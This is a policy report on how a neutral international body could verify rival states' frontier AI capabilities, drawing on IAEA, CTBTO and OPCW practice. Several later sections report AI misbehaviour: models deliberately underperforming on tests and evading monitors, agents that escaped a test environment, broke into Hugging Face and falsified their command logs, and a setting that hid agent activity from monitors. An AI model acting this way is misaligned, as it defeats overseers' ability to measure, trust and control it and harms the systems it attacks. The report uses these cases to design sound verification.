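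Large plants need laboratory samples because instruments that measure nuclear material without destroying it are generally less precise. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives an uncertainty of 1–10% for these instruments and 0.1–1% for laboratory analysis. At a plant that handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 10% error would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, while a 0.1% error would amount to a tenth of one. At a plant ten times the size, even a 0.1% error would amount to a full significant quantity. The agency also relies on cameras and seals, which do not depend on precise measurement.

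### What samples could not settle in Iran

Swipe sampling began in Iraq in the 1990s, when inspectors could not take conventional samples at a nuclear facility that bombing had destroyed. They wiped the damaged equipment with cotton towels, and analysts found uranium in the dust ranging from depleted to highly enriched, which was evidence of the work done there before the bombing.

In Iran, by contrast, sampling led to a dispute that it could not settle. The agency found particles of processed uranium at two places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites. Its questions about them were still unresolved at the end of 2024, and the IAEA said it could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran answered them. The particles were good evidence that nuclear material had been present, but they could not show what Iran had intended to do with it or where the rest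 had gone. To establish that, the agency needed records, explanations and further access.

By 2026 the dispute had widened. The agency warned Iran in a letter that, without declarations and access, it could not rule out that declared nuclear material had gone to other uses (IAEA, 2026). Iran answered that attacks on the country and the threat of more had made normal safeguards legally untenable. Wasil (2024) writes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council after an earlier investigation because it cannot punish a state itself.

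A capability test would have the same limitation. It could show that a state's model can break into hardened networks, but not whether the state plans to use it for that.

### The same steps with an AI model

Most of the steps have some equivalent in AI testing, though several become harder.

| Step | Nuclear sample | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The inspector wipes surfaces at the site | The developer supplies a model, and testers need evidence that it is the right one |
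| Sealing | Sealed bags and paperwork | A cryptographic hash: a short code computed from the weights, which changes if anyone alters them |
| Transport | The cloth goes to Seibersdorf | The testers go to the model or use it remotely |
| Screening | A quick check for radioactivity and main elements | A short set of tasks to show which abilities need a full test |
| Coding | Staff remove the country and site | Staff remove names from transcripts before others score them |
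| Analysis | Separate laboratories use different methods | Separate teams test the same model |
| Evaluation | Analysts compare results with the state's declaration | Analysts compare results with the developer's own scores and the agreed threshold |

Sealing and splitting would be easier with an AI model. Copies of a model can be identical, unlike two pieces of a dusty cloth, which never carry exactly the same particles. Each team can use a hash to confirm that the copies match. Testing also doesn't use up the model, so a third team could repeat a disputed test later if someone had kept a copy.

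Codes would hide the origin of an AI model less well than that of a cloth sample. The IAEA had collected about 15,000 environmental samples from 84 countries by 2021, so a coded cloth could have come from many places, but only a few companies make frontier models. Testers may also learn who made a model by asking it, and experienced testers may recognise its style. The body could train the model to hide its name, but this would change the model being tested. It would be more practical for one team to run the model and another to score edited transcripts. The scorers would then have less opportunity to favour a country, although the first team would still know which model it had and could put less effort into testing it.

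AI testing differs most from the IAEA's work in how samples are collected. A swipe sample can reveal a state's secret nuclear work because that work leaves dust behind, but a model leaves no comparable residue. A capability test is more like the analysis of a nuclear material sample, which checks something the state has already declared. Finding undeclared models would depend on chip monitoring instead.

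### Krawec's study of 24 nuclear tools

The IAEA uses samples alongside other information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. They draw on three streams of information: what states report, what the agency collects through inspections and other safeguards work, and everything else, such as news reports and tips about other states. Krawec attributes much of the system's strength to comparing these streams.

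For each tool, Krawec looked for a counterpart in model development and in computing power. She judged each counterpart's feasibility by its technical complexity, whether it required several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could work. She took no position on whether an IAEA for AI should exist. She discussed three tools at length and rated them very differently.

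Krawec rated the Open Source Information System, a database of public information on nuclear activities, highly. Twice a day, software adds news, scientific articles, social media posts and similar material. It tags each item by country and facility and predicts its relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard the item. A similar database for AI could track model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

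Voluntary reporting received a medium rating. States can report to the IAEA more often than their agreements require and on more subjects, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI developers already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec suggests adding incident reports, announcements of outside audits and detailed results from attempts to make models misbehave. This would depend on companies remaining willing to report, and she thinks the prospect of legislation might make them more willing.

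The tool with a low rating was the physical inventory listing, an itemised account of all the nuclear material at a facility. For AI, data centre operators would confidentially list their chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec considers the idea sound, but it requires a central body with the power to demand the lists.

These ratings mostly reflect how soon someone could start using each tool, and the easiest tool to adopt also needs the least from the country under scrutiny. A public database could alert state B to a new model in state A, and voluntary reports might add A's own test results, but neither would give B an independent measurement of what the model can do. None of the three tools involves analysing a sample, so the high rating for open sources is little evidence of whether the work at Seibersdorf could be adapted to AI.

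### Sending the secret to the laboratory

The IAEA can send subsamples from a dusty cloth to laboratories in rival states because a dishonest laboratory would gain little by keeping one. The dust may reveal something about how a plant processed its uranium, but nobody can build a plant from it. A neutral testing body could not safely distribute frontier models in the same way, because a laboratory that kept a copy of a model's weights would have the model itself.

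The usual reply is that AI testers could work at the developer's data centre and leave with only their results. There are nuclear precedents for testing on site. The IAEA jointly operates a laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan that analyses nuclear material where inspectors collect it. It also uses a system called COMPUCEA to measure uranium samples from enrichment plants, which avoids the difficulties of shipping them.

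The comparison is weaker for equipment. An AI tester in a developer's data centre would probably have to run the model on the developer's own chips, and would need some assurance that nobody had tampered with the hardware or swapped the model. Confidential computing could help, though the UN Scientific Advisory Board has doubts about its security against state-level attackers. For now, on-site testing protects the submitting state's secrets better than it protects the receiving state from deception.

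### Scores that depend on effort

Two competent laboratories that measure the same uranium particle should get the same isotope ratio, within a known error, because the ratio is a property of the particle. Skill still matters, since a careless laboratory might overlook a rare particle. An AI model's score depends on how testers draw out its abilities, and the model, unlike a particle, may deliberately underperform during a test.

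Some of the uncertainty comes from chance, which testers can reduce with more runs. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. About 100 attempts would narrow the margin to roughly 10 percentage points either way. Those attempts would cost about $17,000 at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range. An international body could easily publish a target value for this kind of error.

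More runs would not correct for poor elicitation. A team could run a badly prompted model 1,000 times and get a precise score that was far too low. The states could agree in advance on a minimum effort, including a token budget, a set of tools and a period for further training. They could also require testers to plot scores against the computing time used, as AISI does. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the receiving state would know the model could probably do more.

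Independent teams would help here too, but the body should combine their results differently from a laboratory's repeated measurements of one particle. When two nuclear laboratories disagree, at least one has probably made a mistake, whereas two AI teams may both do honest work and disagree because one found a better method. The higher score is then usually the better estimate of the model's ability, provided that the model had not seen the answers beforehand. Letting the receiving state choose one of the teams would give it some protection against a deliberately weak test, although no number of teams can prove that no better method exists.

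### Testing the testers without a certified model

AI has no equivalent of a certified piece of uranium. Nobody can certify a model's full abilities, because each known score is only the best that someone has achieved so far. Krawec notes that there are also no formal standards for verifying AI development, and argues that verification works properly only with established benchmarks. She proposes an international research initiative to develop them, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, with a particular effort to bring the United States and China together.

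An older model with public weights could serve as a partial substitute. Its weights never change, and every institute can test the same copy. If one team scored far below what others had achieved with the same budget, the neutral testing body would have reason to distrust that team's other low scores. The body could repeat the exercise whenever it trained new staff. But a team could be good at drawing out an older model's abilities and still miss new ones in a frontier model.

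A closer equivalent to a blind control sample would be a model with a hidden ability. Its makers could train it to fail at certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, then give it to the testers without the password. Because the makers would know what the model could do, they could measure how much of the ability the testers recovered. Success would show that the testers could defeat one method of hiding an ability, but a state that wanted to deceive its rival could use another.

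## How the test-ban and chemical weapons bodies divide measurement from judgement

IAEA staff turn laboratory measurements into a conclusion about a state. Two other arms control bodies keep the people who measure further from that judgement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) sends its measurements to all its member states, and each state decides what they mean. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends samples to national laboratories that must keep passing its tests, and its governing board judges compliance. A neutral testing body for AI could adopt elements of either arrangement.

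### From a tremor to a bulletin

The 1996 test-ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. The CTBTO's worldwide network for detecting them will have 337 facilities when complete. Most stations pick up waves travelling through the ground, the oceans or the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Host states own and run the stations. The organisation uses digital signatures and timestamps to show that nobody has altered the data on the way to its International Data Centre in Vienna.

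The CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains that software first looks for signals at each station and then works out which ones came from the same event. It sends member states a list of events after one hour, a fuller one after four hours and a third after six. Nobody checks these lists before they go out, and the CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* acknowledges that the software sometimes attaches a signal to the wrong event. Analysts then correct the results and issue a Reviewed Event Bulletin within two days. According to Qorbani, these bulletins have covered about 760,000 events in 25 years, or more than 80 a day.

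Waves can show that something exploded, but not that the explosion was nuclear. Proof of that comes from radioactive traces, which may take days or weeks to drift to a station. Analysts use weather data to work out where the traces might have come from.

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 1996) requires the secretariat to give all parties equal access to both the raw data and the analysis. Many governments could not interpret a seismic recording without help, so the CTBTO also trains their specialists and supplies "NDC in a box", a software package for setting up a national data centre.

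The International Data Centre does sort events to some extent. A conference poster by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham describes software that screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear. They expect it to remove 32% of events, set aside 35% as too small and find too little data on another 19%. The remaining 14% stay on the list, but they weren't necessarily nuclear tests. A state that distrusts the filter can go back to the raw data.

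### North Korea's test of September 2017

At 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017, 36 seismic stations detected a large event near North Korea's nuclear test site. Member states received the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later. The initial magnitude estimate was 5.8, which the CTBTO later revised to 6.1. The analysts' bulletin of 5 September drew on 131 seismic stations and narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometres. A much smaller event had occurred eight and a half minutes after the first, and later evidence suggested it was the collapse of the cavity left by the explosion.

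After North Korea's September 2017 test, the CTBTO said only that the main event was consistent with a man-made explosion. According to its *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), it could classify the explosion as nuclear only after detecting radioactivity, and its stations never found any from this test. After North Korea's 2013 test, radioactive xenon was detected only after about 55 days.

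National experts assessed North Korea's September 2017 test without waiting for xenon measurements. *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017), from the Norwegian observatory NORSAR, gives an estimated yield of 120 kilotons, based on a magnitude of 5.8. The US Geological Survey's catalogue entry, *M 6.3 Nuclear Explosion* (2017), lists a magnitude of 6.3. The two institutions differed on the size of the event but agreed that it was a nuclear explosion. This was an easy case because North Korea had announced the test.

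### What the missing ratifications prevent

The test-ban treaty is not in force. Forty-four specified states must all ratify it first, and nine had not done so as of February 2026. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that all three were still refusing in August 2026. The monitoring network operates anyway, but *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that states cannot order short-notice inspections until the treaty takes effect.

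In February 2026 a US official accused China of having secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and China called the charge groundless. The CTBTO's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The head of the organisation said that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence (CTBTO, 2026). *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR found a signal that could fit an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

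The American official also alleged that China had muffled the explosion, which a state can do by setting off a device in a large underground cavity. An AI developer could similarly hide what its model can do by training it to underperform on tests. Sending every state the same weak result would not expose this, so someone would need the right to look more closely.

### Two rules for starting an inspection

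If the test-ban treaty were in force, any party could request an on-site inspection, using data from the network, its own lawfully gathered technical information or both. The Executive Council, the organisation's governing board, would have 96 hours to decide. At least 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favour, so 22 members could prevent an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. Once inspectors had sent in a progress report, however, they would carry on unless a majority of the council voted to stop them.

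The chemical weapons rule makes inspection the default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, a "challenge inspection" goes ahead unless three quarters of all council members vote against it within 12 hours, which would take 39 votes on a council of 51. Members may vote to stop an inspection only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state facing it may take part in the decision.

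Neither rule would work unchanged in an AI agreement between two states. If a test needed a majority vote, the state under suspicion could block it alone. Under the chemical weapons rule, neither state could vote, so nobody could stop even a frivolous request. A neutral testing body would need other states on its governing board, or a right to test that did not depend on a vote.

A voting rule that favours inspection also achieves little if no state requests one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, find that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great-power patron. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help with undeclared training, but someone would still have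 to set the threshold, and a developer might learn to stay below it.

Under both treaties, inspectors report facts and the governing board considers whether a state has broken the rules. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, but the inspectors also report how much access they received. Under the test-ban treaty, the inspected state would have 48 hours to comment on a draft and identify material it thought should not circulate. The head of the organisation would decide what to change and attach the state's comments to the report. An AI testing body could easily copy this procedure. A low score would mean much less to the receiving state if the report also recorded that the developer had refused to remove the model's safety training.

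### Laboratories that must keep passing

The OPCW needs laboratories to analyse samples from chemical plants, storage sites and investigations of alleged attacks. In March 2026 it had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries for environmental samples, up from 22 in 18 countries in July 2019 (OPCW, 2019). The United States, Russia and China have two each, and Iran has one. Many belong to armed forces or defence ministries, as do some of the laboratories that analyse nuclear samples for the IAEA.

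To qualify, a laboratory needs accreditation under an international quality standard and good results in the OPCW's proficiency tests. In these tests, laboratories must identify any chemicals relevant to the convention in the samples they receive. There are too many possible chemicals to check only for a short list of likely ones. One laboratory prepares the samples and another helps evaluate the answers. Participants have 15 days from opening the samples to report their results, according to a British government scientist quoted in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. The scientist's laboratory helped design and prepare one of the tests, which required months of quality checks.

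According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must normally take at least one test a year, and its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. After a failure, the OPCW may suspend the laboratory or withdraw its designation. Either way, the laboratory receives no more real samples until it regains its standing, although it can do other work for the OPCW.

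Four of the 29 laboratories were under suspension in March 2026. The published grades show that four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, fell short of the rule. The Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories received only As in the tests from 2023 to 2025, while one American and one British laboratory each received a B. The numbers are small, but they give little reason to suspect that the OPCW's grades follow political alliances.

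A laboratory can pass a test and still be dishonest with a real sample, so the convention's rules require at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site, and allow the inspected state to keep a portion of it. If two laboratories in different countries separately find the same nerve agent, the accused state cannot easily blame the result on one laboratory's mistake or loyalties. If they disagree, the state can use its portion to contest the finding. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* adds that the organisation does not publicly reveal which laboratory worked on which case, which should also make it harder to pressure the analysts.

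### Sending every state the record of an AI test

An AI body that copied the International Data Centre would send all its members the full record of each test, including the prompts, everything the model wrote, the commands it ran, the tools it had and the budget for each attempt. State B's specialists could then decide for themselves whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out the abilities of state A's model. They might notice that the model kept failing because of a faulty tool, or that it stopped early when a simple prompt would have kept it going.

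State A would almost certainly refuse to share its test transcripts with State B. The transcript of a successful cyber attack can be a set of instructions for repeating it, whereas a seismic recording shows roughly where and how large an explosion was, but not how to build the bomb. B could also train its own models on A's transcripts, and developers who saw the test tasks could prepare future models for them.

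A's refusal would also be more effective than North Korea's could have been. Stations in other countries recorded the 2017 explosion without North Korea's consent, whereas outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access.

If states did accept the arrangement, they would need a common format for test records, signatures to show that nobody had edited them, and delivery to every member at the same time. They would also need national centres with people able to read the records, and rules against passing them on. Models with public weights would be the easiest place to begin, because A would have fewer secrets to protect. But B could already test those models at home, so it would gain less from the body's work. A less open arrangement would have to limit what each state received, and that choice would depend on how much a verdict alone can reveal.

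The approach is better suited to monitoring computing power. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, with on-site inspections as a second layer. They take the structure partly from the CTBTO and would model the institution on the OPCW. The data could still be sensitive, but they would not include instructions for an attack.

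### Accrediting the institutes that already exist

A body modelled on the OPCW's laboratory network would accredit national institutes such as Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, then choose among them for each test. China would need to nominate at least one institute of its own. The secretariat could stay small, but it would need to write a quality standard, run proficiency tests and suspend institutes that failed them.

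A proficiency test needs an answer that the organisers know and the participants do not. Chemists can add a known compound to a sample. For AI, the organisers could use models with a hidden ability, and include some without one to catch institutes that exaggerate. They should probably test institutes more than once a year, because elicitation methods change much faster than methods of chemical analysis. A fixed pass rule would also help politically, because the head of the secretariat could suspend an American or Chinese institute by pointing to its grades, without having to defend a personal judgement.

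Choosing the institutes for a real test would be harder. In a chemical weapons dispute between two large powers, the OPCW can turn to laboratories in countries such as Switzerland or Singapore. Few countries have institutes that can test a frontier model well, so the new body might have to help build them in countries both sides trust. The OPCW does something similar through a twinning programme, in which pairs of laboratories exchange staff for training.

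If two AI institutes agreed on a low score, that would be weaker evidence than two chemical laboratories agreeing, because both institutes might have used the same poor method. If the institutes' staff had to test the model at the developer's site to keep its weights secure, the body would also struggle to hide which institute was doing the work.

Accreditation could start before any state agreed to submit a frontier model. Institutes could take proficiency tests on models built for the purpose, which would contain no developer's secrets. Rival governments would then have some evidence of how competent each other's testers were before they had to rely on them.

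## How a test would run, from submission to result

The published designs for a neutral testing body include little detail about the test procedure. In 2026, private evaluators worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google let outsiders test one of its models on encrypted hardware. None of this involved rival states, but it gives a fair idea of how most of the steps could work and where a suspicious government would find fault with them.

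### Notice, and agreement on the version

A test would start when state A's developer told the body that a model was due. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines a related practice, in which a company gives independent evaluators much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee has. It suggests triggers for an assessment, including a large gain in capability, new tools for the model, more computing time per task, and a serious incident. Many of these events are visible only inside the company, so the body would depend on it to report them. A fixed schedule, such as one test every three months, would avoid that problem, but the developer would know the test dates in advance and could prepare for them.

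A developer with a few weeks' warning could train its model to do badly on the test. To guard against this, the body could require the developer to register a hash of the weights at intervals during training and to keep those earlier versions. If the body then tested an earlier version and found it more capable than the final one, the developer would have to explain the drop. Scher and Thiergart describe more elaborate audit trails that could show whether one model is a slightly altered copy of another. They point out that developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so an agreement would need to say how much change requires a new test. The result is good evidence about the model that A uses only if the body tested that model.

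### Terms of access

Before a test begins, the parties have to agree on how much access the testers will get. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to train it further. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and training data. Testers can draw firmer conclusions when they have deeper access.

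Security risks grow with access too. Hurel and colleagues, of the British defence think tank RUSI, rate the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an outsider could plant a hidden flaw or remove safety controls. Even black-box access carries some risk, since someone who asks enough questions can train an imitation on the answers. The ratings are expert judgements, made in a series of workshops, about the risks of giving access to private evaluators. A government would probably see greater risks in giving access to inspectors who reported to its rival.

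A capability test needs some of the riskier access, because drawing out a model's full abilities involves training it further. The testers could train a spare copy of the model so that their changes never reached the working version. Hurel and colleagues also recommend session logs, staff screening and credentials that expire automatically. Carelessness can do as much damage as espionage. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

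### The developer's own premises

The simplest arrangement is for inspectors to visit the developer. Charnock and colleagues describe two visits by METR, an independent American evaluator. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents, and found that changing a single setting could hide much of an agent's activity. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators planned to spend two days on site but needed six. Their AI-assisted analysis of transcripts and messages cost about $400,000 in model usage.

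The visitors at OpenAI could not query the model involved, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI hosted them willingly, but a developer protecting a national secret would have reason to leave larger gaps.

Under this arrangement the body would hold only its notes and its report. Inspectors would work on company laptops, perhaps in a locked room, and company lawyers could review their notes before the inspectors left. State A would keep its weights but might lose some know-how, since visitors overhear conversations and see how engineers work. State B would have more to worry about, because the developer would own the machines and could swap the model, copy the test tasks or tamper with the scores. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may find it hard to be sure they are seeing the true code.

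On-site testing also takes the fewest resources to start, mainly staff time and computing. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host independent evaluators, but admitting inspectors acting for a rival state would be a much bigger step.

### A sealed facility in a neutral country

The body could instead run tests in its own building in a country that both states trusted. Scher and Thiergart call this a mutually trusted data centre. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose small "trusted clusters" of chips that both sides could physically secure, though they note that these still have to be built.

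State A's staff would bring the encrypted weights, and the body would load them onto machines with no outside connection. Engineers from both states could inspect the machines beforehand and watch the body wipe the storage afterwards. Testers would have the most freedom under this arrangement, because they could train the model further, study its internal activity and change their methods as they went, without showing the developer their tasks.

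The drawback is that the body would be a prime target for spies, because it would briefly hold a complete copy of A's best model alongside a test that might reveal what B's specialists know. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information on protecting AI systems, lists theft of weights, exposure of data and tampering as possible results of an attack, and adds that AI agents might compromise the systems they run on. A body that tests whether models can break into networks would have to take that possibility seriously, especially as the Hugging Face break-in began during one of OpenAI's internal tests.

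State B would still need assurance that A had brought the right model. The facility would probably also be the most expensive option. It would need enough modern chips to run the largest models, regular replacements for those chips, permanent guards and a host government willing to stay out. Because it would serve only a handful of companies, much of it might sit idle between tests.

### Remote testing through protected hardware

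Remote testing would use confidential computing to keep the model and the test hidden from each other's owners. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that outside evaluators had tested a Google model without seeing its weights, and without Google seeing their prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the procedure:

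1. One side rents a machine with a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware that encrypts everything it holds in memory.
2. Each side obtains a signed hash of the software running in the enclave and compares it with the hash of the software it expects.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, while the evaluator uploads the test tasks and the scoring code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, and a program checks that those parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
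5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they have agreed should receive it. The enclave then shuts down.

Whoever rents the machine can also switch it off. This hardly matters between cooperating companies, but a state could do it to stop a test that was going badly. A treaty would need to treat an unexplained shutdown as a refusal to submit the model.

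AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute used the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The pilot protected real secrets, whereas a 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AISI had used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the software. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' information.

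The pilot is good evidence that the method works between partners, but the method is weaker between rivals because its protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the enclave's signed report, while Intel and NVIDIA made the protected chips. AVERI accepted this arrangement knowing it could not check all of Google's code. China would have little reason to accept a result that depended on three American companies. Scher and Thiergart add that NVIDIA's protection is not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a government hosting the machine would have plenty of time to attempt.

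The method is also limited in scale. AVERI's test used a single chip, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that the protection did not yet cover work spread across several chips. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to large groups of chips. Testers would also find it hard to improvise if the developer had to approve each new program.

A purpose-built device might solve some of these problems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one that would reveal only the final result to each side, much as an information barrier does in nuclear inspections. For now, an enclave adds under 5% in computing overhead, according to NVIDIA figures that Trask and colleagues cite. They found that the bottleneck was legal agreements and code review.

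| Site | What the body holds | Main risk to the submitting state | Main risk to the receiving state | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | Notes and a report | Inspectors learn how the company works | The developer swaps the model or tampers with the machines | Low at first, mostly staff time |
| Sealed facility | The weights and the test, until it deletes them | Someone steals the weights | The developer brings a weaker model | High, for chips, guards and a building |
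| Protected hardware | Its own tests and the result | A flaw in the hardware exposes the weights | The host stops the test or attacks the chip | Little extra computing, but much legal work and code review |

For the first tests, it may be more practical for the body to install its own small cluster at the developer's site, under its own seals and guards. The weights would then stay on the developer's premises, but the developer would not control the machines. B would still have doubts. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

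### Fixing time, tools and computing budget

Secure hardware can help show that a test ran as agreed, but not that it was demanding enough. Scher and Thiergart think that securing a test mostly means solving narrow technical problems, while making it effective will take a long scientific effort. The score still depends on how hard the testers try. In its description of joint exercises by national institutes, AISI warns that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

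If a treaty didn't specify the time, tools and computing power available to testers, the states would argue about them after seeing the result. State A could dismiss a high score by saying the testers had made an unrealistic effort, and State B could dismiss a low one by saying they had done too little. Setting the same minimum effort in advance for both countries' models would prevent much of that argument.

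The treaty should set the length of a visit in working days with full access, so that a developer could not use up the visit with delays. Charnock and colleagues warn that a hard deadline can discourage evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings, while an open-ended visit makes costs hard to predict. The investigation at OpenAI took three times as long as planned. A minimum period with a right to extend it, up to a fixed limit, would be a reasonable compromise.

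A model that cannot run programs will fail at many attacks it could otherwise carry out, so the permitted tools should include at least those a skilled user could obtain on the day of the test. The secretariat would need to be able to update the list of tools without renegotiating the treaty.

The computing budget is harder to settle, because A's government could always use more computing power than the body. A model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion. The states could write the budget into the capability threshold, so that a model crosses the threshold if it breaks into a network within a given number of tokens and attempts. B would then know what the result covered, and could estimate how much more the model might do with A's resources.

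All these figures should be minimums. If testers find a cheap method that doubles the model's score, they should be free to use it. Even then, Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out everything a sufficiently advanced system can do.

### When a model fails the test

Suppose a model fails to break into a network in all 12 attempts. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 12 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹². This falls to 5% when p is about 22%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test cannot rule out that the model succeeds one time in five. An attacker whose model had a 22% success rate would have about a 92% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts. To bring the upper limit for p below 5%, the testers would need 59 failures in a row.

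The calculation also holds only if the model performs as well as it can during the test. Some 2026 models recognise tests, and some underperform on certain tasks. Charnock and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that its Astra model, when prompted to underperform, could evade even monitors designed to catch this. They also report that the rate at which o3, an older OpenAI model, openly recognised tests rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of its training. The Astra result shows what the model can do when instructed, not what it does habitually, but state B would have to consider that A's developer might give that instruction.

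A finding of "not capable" is much weaker than a finding of "capable", because a model may fail a test despite having the skill. Testers can reduce the doubt by disguising test tasks as ordinary work and by training a spare copy of the model on similar tasks to bring out a hidden skill. Keeping the test secret also helps, although a developer could still train the model to do badly at hacking in general.

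The body could report that the model did not cross the threshold in a stated number of attempts, with stated tools and budget. It should never use the words "not capable". *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends attaching explicit conditions to findings and letting the findings lapse when those conditions no longer hold. If A trained the model further or gave it better tools, B should stop relying on the old result.

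### Scoring, comment and deletion

Scores should come from records the model could not have altered. On a cyber range, for instance, the target machines can log each step an attacker completes. The model's own transcript is less reliable. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents learned to falsify the record of their commands, and METR and Redwood Research found such techniques in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart suggest the same check for scores that developers report themselves.

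State A and its developer would then see a draft. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the company a limited time to correct errors and request redactions of sensitive details. The evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. OpenAI had much more power over the METR and Redwood report, because it could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues also discuss clauses that would let a developer block publication, which might encourage companies to volunteer for testing. A treaty could not give A that right, because B might then receive only reassuring reports.

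Finally, the body would close the testers' accounts and destroy what it no longer needed, starting with spare copies of the model, especially any that no longer refused dangerous requests. Hurel and colleagues consider access that continues after it is needed a separate security risk, and recommend termination checklists and contractual duties to destroy data. An enclave automates part of this, because the chip destroys its temporary encryption key when the enclave stops.

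Deleting everything would make later disputes impossible to settle. The developer could keep a sealed copy of the tested weights while the body kept the hash. Until the time for objections had passed, the logs could stay in a store that opened only with keys from both states. Inspectors would still remember what they had seen, so the body would need a cooling-off rule for staff of every nationality. US law imposes a one-year ban on some senior bank examiners taking paid work with a bank they supervised, and Charnock and colleagues suggest similar cooling-off periods for AI evaluators.

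## Who designs the tests and sets the thresholds

Before a neutral body could test anything, its members would have to decide which dangers to test for, which tests to use, what score counts as crossing the threshold, and when any of these may change. Two states might agree, for example, to test for cyber attacks on a simulated network that takes 32 steps to break into, to set the threshold at three complete break-ins in ten attempts, and to review the arrangement every six months.

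Negotiators could write each decision into the treaty, or leave it to the governing board, the secretariat's experts, or each state separately.

| Decision | Treaty text | Governing board | Secretariat | Each state separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers | Gives a clear mandate that is hard to extend | Can add a danger after a vote | Experts would define threats to national security | States would test for different things |
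| Which tests | Developers can read them and prepare | Governments would bargain over tasks and might leak them | Can keep tasks secret and replace them quickly | Covers each state's own worries but invites biased choices |
| What score counts | Certain, but tied to the models of the day | Governments answer for the level of risk | Consistent, but experts would decide how much risk is acceptable | Each state could declare its rival's model dangerous |
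| When to change | Needs a new round of ratification | As fast as the voting rule allows | Fastest, but could bind states to rules they never accepted | Either state could drop an inconvenient threshold |

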